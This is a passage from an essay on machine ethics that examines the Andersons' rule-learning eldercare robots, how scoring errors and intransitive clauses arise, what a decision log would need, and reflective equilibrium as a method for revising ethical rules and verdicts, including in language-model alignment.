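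Suppose the doctor types 24 hours instead of eight. The email goes out after 12 hours, when the harm has already happened. The clauses are fine, and anyone who reads the doctor's entry can find the mistake.

The Andersons also imagine a more capable EthEl that spends the day among the residents of a care home. In the 2015 version of the story, a resident who is busy talking says he will take his medication later, and EthEl accepts this. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in much pain, EthEl fetches a nurse. EthEl also gives a set of scores to each new request, such as fetching a book, but the story doesn't explain how. Such scoring would be hard to build because residents can ask for almost anything.

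### Six actions and ten clauses

A later eldercare robot chooses among six actions. It can charge its battery, remind a patient about medication, engage someone who hasn't moved for a while, warn a patient that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or seek a task. Its seven duties are to keep commitments, stay ready for use, prevent harm, do good, avoid a lack of interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Liao and colleagues print the robot's rule and an example of its scores.

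The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree turns these into 42 scores, one for each pairing of an action with a duty. A program learned the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, so this robot learned both its rule and its way of scoring.

In the printed example, the robot has a full battery and has reminded a patient to take his medication, and he has refused. All six actions score 0 on interaction and mobility. On the other five duties they score:

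| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm prevention | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The rule has ten clauses. "Any" marks a minimum so low that it excludes nothing:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm prevention | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Mobility |
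|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | any | any | −2 | any | any | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | any | any | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | any | 1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | any | 1 | −1 | any | any | −1 |

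Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is one point better, so warning satisfies clause 5 and notifying satisfies no clause against it. Warning is also preferred to seeking a task under clause 7, because it is two points better on harm prevention. The full order, from most to least preferred, is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns the patient.

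Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores for another situation, apparently the moment when a reminder falls due. Reminding gets +1 for keeping commitments and every other action gets −1. Their slides show "remind" as the preferable action. Applying the ten clauses gives the same result, with clause 8 deciding all five comparisons.

These choices are sensible, but none of the ten perceptions covers how dangerous a missed dose is, which the doctor entered in the 2010 version. As Liao and colleagues describe the later robot, the tree receives only the ten answers. It would therefore give the same scores whether a patient refused a vitamin pill or a heart drug, and the robot would warn the patient in either case.

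### When the sorting has no right answer

Sorting only works if the comparisons fit together. If one action beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third. The Andersons write that a principle can define an ordering like this, but the ten printed clauses don't guarantee it. Suppose three actions have these scores and are equal on the other five duties:

| Action | Readiness | Good |
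|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 | −1 |
| Answer a question | 0 | 0 |
| Seek a task | −2 | 1 |

By clause 4, answering beats charging and seeking a task beats answering, since the winner in each case is one point better on good and only two points worse on readiness. But charging beats seeking a task by clause 9, because its four-point lead on readiness is enough. No clause reverses any of these comparisons, so every action loses to another. The robot's choice would depend on the sorting procedure and perhaps on the order in which a programmer had listed the actions.

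No published situation contains these three sets of scores, and with only six actions the problem may never come up. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, so a program could easily check by sorting the actions in each one and reporting any circles.

### What the team demonstrated

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes putting the method into a simulated robot and a physical one, again a Nao. This is good evidence that a learned rule can control a robot's decisions. The printed examples also show the robot choosing sensibly in two situations.

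It is much weaker evidence that the robot would treat elderly people well. Neither the 2017 slides nor Liao and colleagues report a trial with patients or how often the robot misjudged what was happening. In *EthEl*, a web page by Franz, the company whose programming software the project used, Michael Anderson calls the earlier work with Nao preliminary to GenEth.

Nobody seems to have reported using any of these robots outside the laboratory. The "deployment" heading on Anderson and Anderson's project website refers to putting a principle into a system, and the site's list of projects includes no trial in a care home.

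### A wrong action from a sound clause

Suppose that, in the example of the refused medication, the tree mistakenly gives warning a 0 for harm prevention instead of a 1, perhaps because 0 was the right score before the patient refused. Every other score and every clause stays the same.

Notifying is now one point better than warning on harm prevention and one point worse on autonomy. It satisfies clause 7, which allows any difference in autonomy, while warning satisfies no clause when compared with notifying. The robot therefore emails the doctor without warning the patient first.

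The right repair is to give the tree a correct example. Someone who saw only this result might instead blame clause 7 and add a minimum of 0 for autonomy. They would also have to change clause 10, which would still support notifying. The changed rule would then give wrong answers when the scores were right. Because warning slightly reduces autonomy, it would no longer be preferred to seeking a task, and the robot might leave a patient without his medicine to look for someone who wanted a drink.

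The explanation Liao and colleagues designed would make this mistake hard to notice. They write that the existing robot can't explain its actions. To explain them, they represent each choice as a set of arguments that can attack one another. The case for an action fails if another action's scores, together with a clause, defeat it. In the correct example, warning wins because nothing defeats it, and charging fails because warning defeats it by clause 7.

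However, the method normally leaves actions that satisfy no duty out of its explanations. With the wrong score, warning satisfies none, so the explanation omits it. A nurse would correctly learn that notifying ranked above charging and seeking a task, but not that the robot had considered a warning.

The arguments also can't challenge a score for being inaccurate. The scores of one action can only lose to the scores of another.

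Liao and colleagues point out that a robot's perceptions can be unreliable, and add rules for spotting contradictions. If the robot registers its battery as both low and fully charged, and knows that the battery is faulty, it concludes that the battery is low. But if it hears "I'll take it" when the patient said "I won't take it", there may be no contradiction to find, and the scores could be correct for a patient who had agreed, even though this one refused.

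This limits how far a readable rule can answer the charge of opacity. Anyone can check that warning beats notifying on the scores in the table, but it is harder to check that the patient refused if the evidence comes from a speech recogniser whose workings nobody can follow. The same would be true if a trained model predicted the harm from a missed dose, instead of a doctor entering it.

Newer robots are likely to depend more on such models. Berlinger et al. (2026) report that ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone, runs on large language models. A designer could add readable clauses to a robot like this, but a language model would probably still have to decide whether "maybe after lunch" was a refusal.

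### What a log must record

Tracing the email to the doctor back to its clause and training cases would explain it, but wouldn't show that it was a mistake. To check the explanation, a nurse or engineer would need a log with at least:

- the sensor data behind each perception, such as a recording of the patient's reply
- the ten perceptions, and anything the overseer entered
- the scores of all six actions on all seven duties
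- the clause that decided each comparison, and the training cases behind it
- the versions of the tree and the rule that were running, and how the robot broke any ties

The scores of the rejected actions are essential here because the robot chose to notify, and the mistake is in the scores for warning. The tree's version matters because someone may have retrained it since. If the new tree scores warning correctly, nobody could reproduce the mistake from the perceptions alone.

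Adding the training cases to an explanation would take extra work. Liao and colleagues leave the formal link between a principle and its cases to future work, so their explanations include the clause but not the cases behind it.

The recordings are the most awkward item, since the robot would make them in people's bedrooms. A care home might reasonably delete them after a few days. A reviewer could then still confirm that the robot had registered a refusal and responded correctly, but could no longer confirm that the patient had actually refused.

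## Revising rules and verdicts against each other

Suppose a care robot scores a patient's refusal correctly and applies its rule correctly, but then does something an ethicist thinks is wrong. Either the rule or the ethicist is mistaken. The Andersons' systems revise the rule, because they look for one that fits every verdict. Many philosophers would be willing to revise either the rule or the verdict. They would adjust rules and verdicts to each other until they are consistent, a method called reflective equilibrium.

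### Goodman, Rawls and the Andersons

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics. The Andersons cite his 1951 paper, which outlines a decision procedure for ethics, but he described the method itself in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

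Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgments and extend them to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions of what happens next:

- In narrow reflective equilibrium, people match principles to their initial judgments and change those judgments only in minor ways.
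- In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from ethics and the sciences. Any judgment may change, and Rawls regards even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed.

Rawls described narrow reflective equilibrium but endorsed the wide version, which also takes background theories into account. These theories can count against a verdict directly. In an example from *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025), a theory of framing effects lowers someone's confidence in a moral judgment. An ethicist who learned that her verdicts depended on the order of the cases would have reason to doubt them even before comparing them with any principles.

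Anderson and colleagues write that their method "essentially adopts" Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They abstract a principle from verdicts, test it on further cases and refine it. They think the plausible rule they obtained supports Rawls's method. But they describe only changing principles when new cases require it, and don't mention the other half of reflective equilibrium, which is changing a verdict when a good principle opposes it.

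### When the rule opposes a verdict

When a patient refuses an injection out of panic, with some harm and no other benefit at stake, MedEthEx returns "try again". Suppose an ethicist then says "accept".

Fitting the program to the new verdict narrows its third clause and adds a fifth. These changes have the side effect on severe harm described earlier.

An ethicist using reflective equilibrium could instead withdraw her verdict and leave the original four clauses unchanged. She might do this after noticing that she would try again if the harm were severe, or if the patient also stood to lose some benefit, and then finding nothing special about this patient except that she felt sorry for him.

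GenEth offers to withdraw a verdict only when two verdicts contradict each other and no rule can fit both. The five verdicts here fit a rule, so the program would revise its clauses without asking the ethicist. She could still read the new rule, dislike it, delete the case and train the program again. The Andersons' claim is therefore true of a careful ethicist working with the program, but not of the learning program by itself. The published GenEth dialogue about medication isn't an example of such care, because the ethicist keeps her verdict in each of its three conflicts and adds a feature or widens a scale instead.

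MedEthEx's third clause should not overrule the ethicist as things stand, though, because it rests on a single verdict, the one about the chemotherapy patient. A principle can justify overturning a verdict if it accounts for many other verdicts or is convincing in its own right. The case for overruling the ethicist would be much stronger if she had also judged the other five cases in which a less than fully autonomous refusal leads to harm, and had said "try again" in each.

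### A score for equilibrium

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium rarely specify how good a rule must be before it may overturn a verdict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model that specifies this in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

The model starts with a pool of sentences about a topic, together with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict with one another, but she can't accept both a sentence and its own negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

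*Z* = *α*<sub>A</sub> × account + *α*<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + *α*<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The three weights are zero or more and add up to one. Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a penalty:

- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs one point, and each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted costs 0.3. The penalty is the total divided by the size of the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
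- **Systematicity** favours few principles with many consequences. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the person has moved from her initial commitments. Each one that she drops or reverses costs one point, again divided by the size of the pool. New commitments cost nothing.

To apply this to the panicking patient, take a pool of nine sentences, all about refusals that aren't fully autonomous. Six are verdicts of "try again", one for each combination of harm (some or severe) and benefit (none, some or large). The other three are rules:

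- the broad rule: try again if there is any harm
- a narrower rule: try again if there is any harm and also some benefit at stake
- another narrower rule: try again if the harm is severe

Each rule implies the verdicts it covers, and the broad rule implies the two narrower ones. The ethicist starts by accepting five of the verdicts and rejecting the sixth, because she would accept the panicking patient's refusal. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their own examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), four possible results score as follows:

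| Result | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule, "accept" verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Broad rule, "accept" verdict kept despite the contradiction | 0.988 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Two narrower rules, "accept" verdict kept but unexplained | 0.988 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.984 |
| Two narrower rules, with the "accept" verdict as a third principle | 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.973 |

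In the first row, the ethicist reverses one initial commitment out of a pool of nine, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/9)² = 0.988. In the last row, she needs three principles to cover nine sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/9)² = 0.951. The first row has the highest score, so she gives up her verdict.

The last row is closest to what ILP does, because the program must keep every verdict and can only look for simple rules among those that fit them all.

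Swapping the weights for account and faithfulness would give the second row the highest score, and the ethicist would keep both the rule and the verdict that contradicts it. This would not be an equilibrium in the model, which also requires the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

The choice of sentences matters as much. Suppose the pool also contained the single rule "try again in these five cases and accept in the sixth". This principle would imply all the ethicist's verdicts, so it would score a perfect 1 and she would keep her verdict. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving such complicated principles out of the pool. That seems sensible, but then whoever sets up the pool decides which rules are too contrived to consider and therefore, in this example, whether she keeps her verdict.

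### How the model reaches an equilibrium

The person in the model alternates between two steps rather than comparing every possible combination of theory and commitments at once. She keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps the theory fixed and picks the best commitments. She repeats this until neither step changes anything. In the example, the first step selects the broad rule, the second reverses the verdict on the panicking patient, and then she stops. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

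The process doesn't always reach the best combination of theory and commitments, because each step improves only one of the two. In tests with 500 random sets of initial commitments, it reached a combination with the highest possible score 95% of the time. In 75% of these cases, the theory also implied all the commitments and nothing else, which is the model's strictest standard of equilibrium. With the commitments from the four worked examples and randomly varied weights, the figures were 88% and 65%.

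When the model starts from very few verdicts, it can produce a trivial result, in which a single commitment is also the whole theory. If the ethicist in the example starts with only two verdicts, "try again" for the chemotherapy patient and "accept" for the panicking one, then with the same weights she adopts the first as her entire theory and drops the second. Her theory agrees perfectly with her remaining verdict but covers only one patient. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) analyse such results in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They tested the original model and three variants and found that the behaviour depends heavily on the weights and the size of the pool, so they draw no general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

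### Do different people end up in the same place?

A learned rule would carry more authority if ethicists who began with different verdicts reached the same equilibrium. But even one person may be able to reach several equilibria. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, the initial commitments fit two incompatible theories equally well, and the model picks between them at random.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model to simulate groups of ten people. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Each simulated person goes through the cases one at a time. When her intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. MedEthEx can change its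 rule but cannot drop or postpone a verdict.

People who started with different rules hardly ever agreed in the end. The ten of them reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but the group still drifted apart, and it did so more when people had more intuitions. Each intuition is another chance for a conflict, and each conflict is another choice that two people can make differently. The group came close to a single equilibrium only when its members also shared:

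- their habits for resolving conflicts
- their view of which features matter most
- the number of their intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter find it implausible that real people would share all of this. They also made it easy for each simulated person to reach an equilibrium, so they expect a more realistic model to produce less agreement. But their simulated people, unlike real ethicists, never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would increase agreement, and they compare it with the way courts use precedents to keep judges' decisions consistent.

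In simulations with the weighted score, different starting points also often lead to different equilibria, but people tend to agree a little more at the end than at the beginning. One reason is probably that rewarding systematicity leaves only a few attractive theories to choose from.

Two ethicists using GenEth would diverge most easily in how they resolve a contradiction. Their rules could then fit the same verdicts but lead to different advice later, as the case of the silent patient showed. Averaging the rules would make little sense, so the ethicists would have to discuss what silence means.

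### Coherence in language models

Brophy proposes wide reflective equilibrium as a framework for making language models behave acceptably. His main criticism of Constitutional AI is that the model criticises and revises its replies in light of the written principles, but the replies never lead to a change in the principles. In MedEthEx, by contrast, the verdicts shape the rule and the rule can't change a verdict. Brophy wants developers to give the principles heavy weight but keep them open to revision, and to draw on background theories from other fields. A company can already rewrite its constitution whenever it likes, so his proposal would mainly add a regular procedure for deciding when a troubling reply counts as evidence against a principle.

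(Brophy wrongly lists MedEthEx among systems whose moral rules people code by hand.)

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a more literal version of mutual adjustment. Researchers had found that language models can become more accurate without being given the right answers, for example by debating or by training on their own outputs. Qiu and colleagues argue that such methods all search, exactly or approximately, for the most coherent set of answers. They connect this search with reflective equilibrium.

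The procedure measures the coherence of a set of answers by how well they predict one another. It multiplies the probability that the model gives to the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The logarithm of the product is the coherence of the set. To raise it, the procedure repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given all the other current answers.

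Suppose a model says "accept" for the antibiotic patient but "try again" for a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on the same religious grounds. When the procedure returns to the transfusion case, the first answer makes "accept" more likely, so the verdict will probably change. If the procedure returns to the antibiotic patient first, that verdict might change to "try again" instead. With many similar cases in the set, the exception would usually change to match the majority.

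When a learner has a few correct answers and many unanswered questions, it may fit the correct answers by accident. A preference for coherent sets of answers reduces this risk. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among preferences of the same general kind, the one based on the best available approximation to the source of the correct answers guarantees the highest accuracy in the worst case. In practice, they treat a language model's original training as the best approximation. In their preliminary experiments, measures of coherence indicated truthfulness better than a language model's judgments of the answers did.

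This procedure adjusts answers to fit other answers and needs no principles. It is close to Rawls's approach, which allowed considered judgments at every level of generality. If someone added general questions to the set, such as whether a doctor may keep pressing a competent patient, the coherent set would include something like a principle. But the model's training would still hold the answers together, and nobody can read that training as they would a written rule.

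The theorem also transfers badly to ethics. It requires the model's training to approximate a source of correct answers, but on moral questions the training data approximates what people have written. Qiu and colleagues themselves say the hidden supervision comes from the model's original training. If most of that text reflects the assumption that doctors know best, a procedure that makes the answers more coherent could easily make them more paternalistic too.

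### Coherent prejudices

This is a new form of the old objection that reflective equilibrium may simply tidy up the prejudices people bring to it. Brophy attributes the objection to the philosophers R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, among others. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative the method is depends on the weights, since a lower weight for faithfulness lets people move further from where they started.

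But moving further isn't always an improvement, and a preference for simple rules can favour a prejudice. Suppose ethicists from a more paternalistic age had given the same verdicts on MedEthEx's four training cases, except that they chose "try again" for the antibiotic patient. Working through the differentials shows that their verdicts need only three clauses instead of four, because one clause about harm now covers both him and the chemotherapy patient. A method that rewards short rules would count this in favour of the paternalists' verdicts.

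The best reply relies on wide reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, requires background theories to have support beyond the judgments used to justify the principles. Research showing that outsiders underestimate the quality of life of disabled people passes this test, and it could lead the paternalists to lower some of their benefit scores. A theory that patients rarely know their own interests fails the test if the only evidence is a list of refusals that the paternalists already regard as mistakes.

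The Andersons' programs have no input for such research. The "background knowledge" in ILP has a similar name, but it can't count against a verdict. An ethicist would have to read the research herself and then change her scores or verdicts.

Even wide reflective equilibrium does not guarantee that a person will correct a mistaken view because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory affects the equilibrium only if it persuades the person. A paternalist could read all the evidence, find none of it convincing, and keep both his verdicts and his rule. Defenders can reply, probably correctly, that no other method would persuade him either, but his case is still a reason to be modest about what an equilibrium proves.

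The choice of starting judgments can make matters worse. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality and liberty. Discarding the uncertain judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve this person's view.

The Andersons train only on cases with a consensus, which has a similar effect. In the paternalistic age, a few ethicists may have thought that the doctor should accept the antibiotic patient's refusal. Their dissent would have removed the case from the training set, and the program would have learned from the paternalists' remaining verdicts. A developer could instead keep the disputed cases in a separate file and train the program twice for each one, once with the majority's verdict and once with the dissenters'. Comparing the two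 rules would show how much the program's advice on other cases depends on the dispute.
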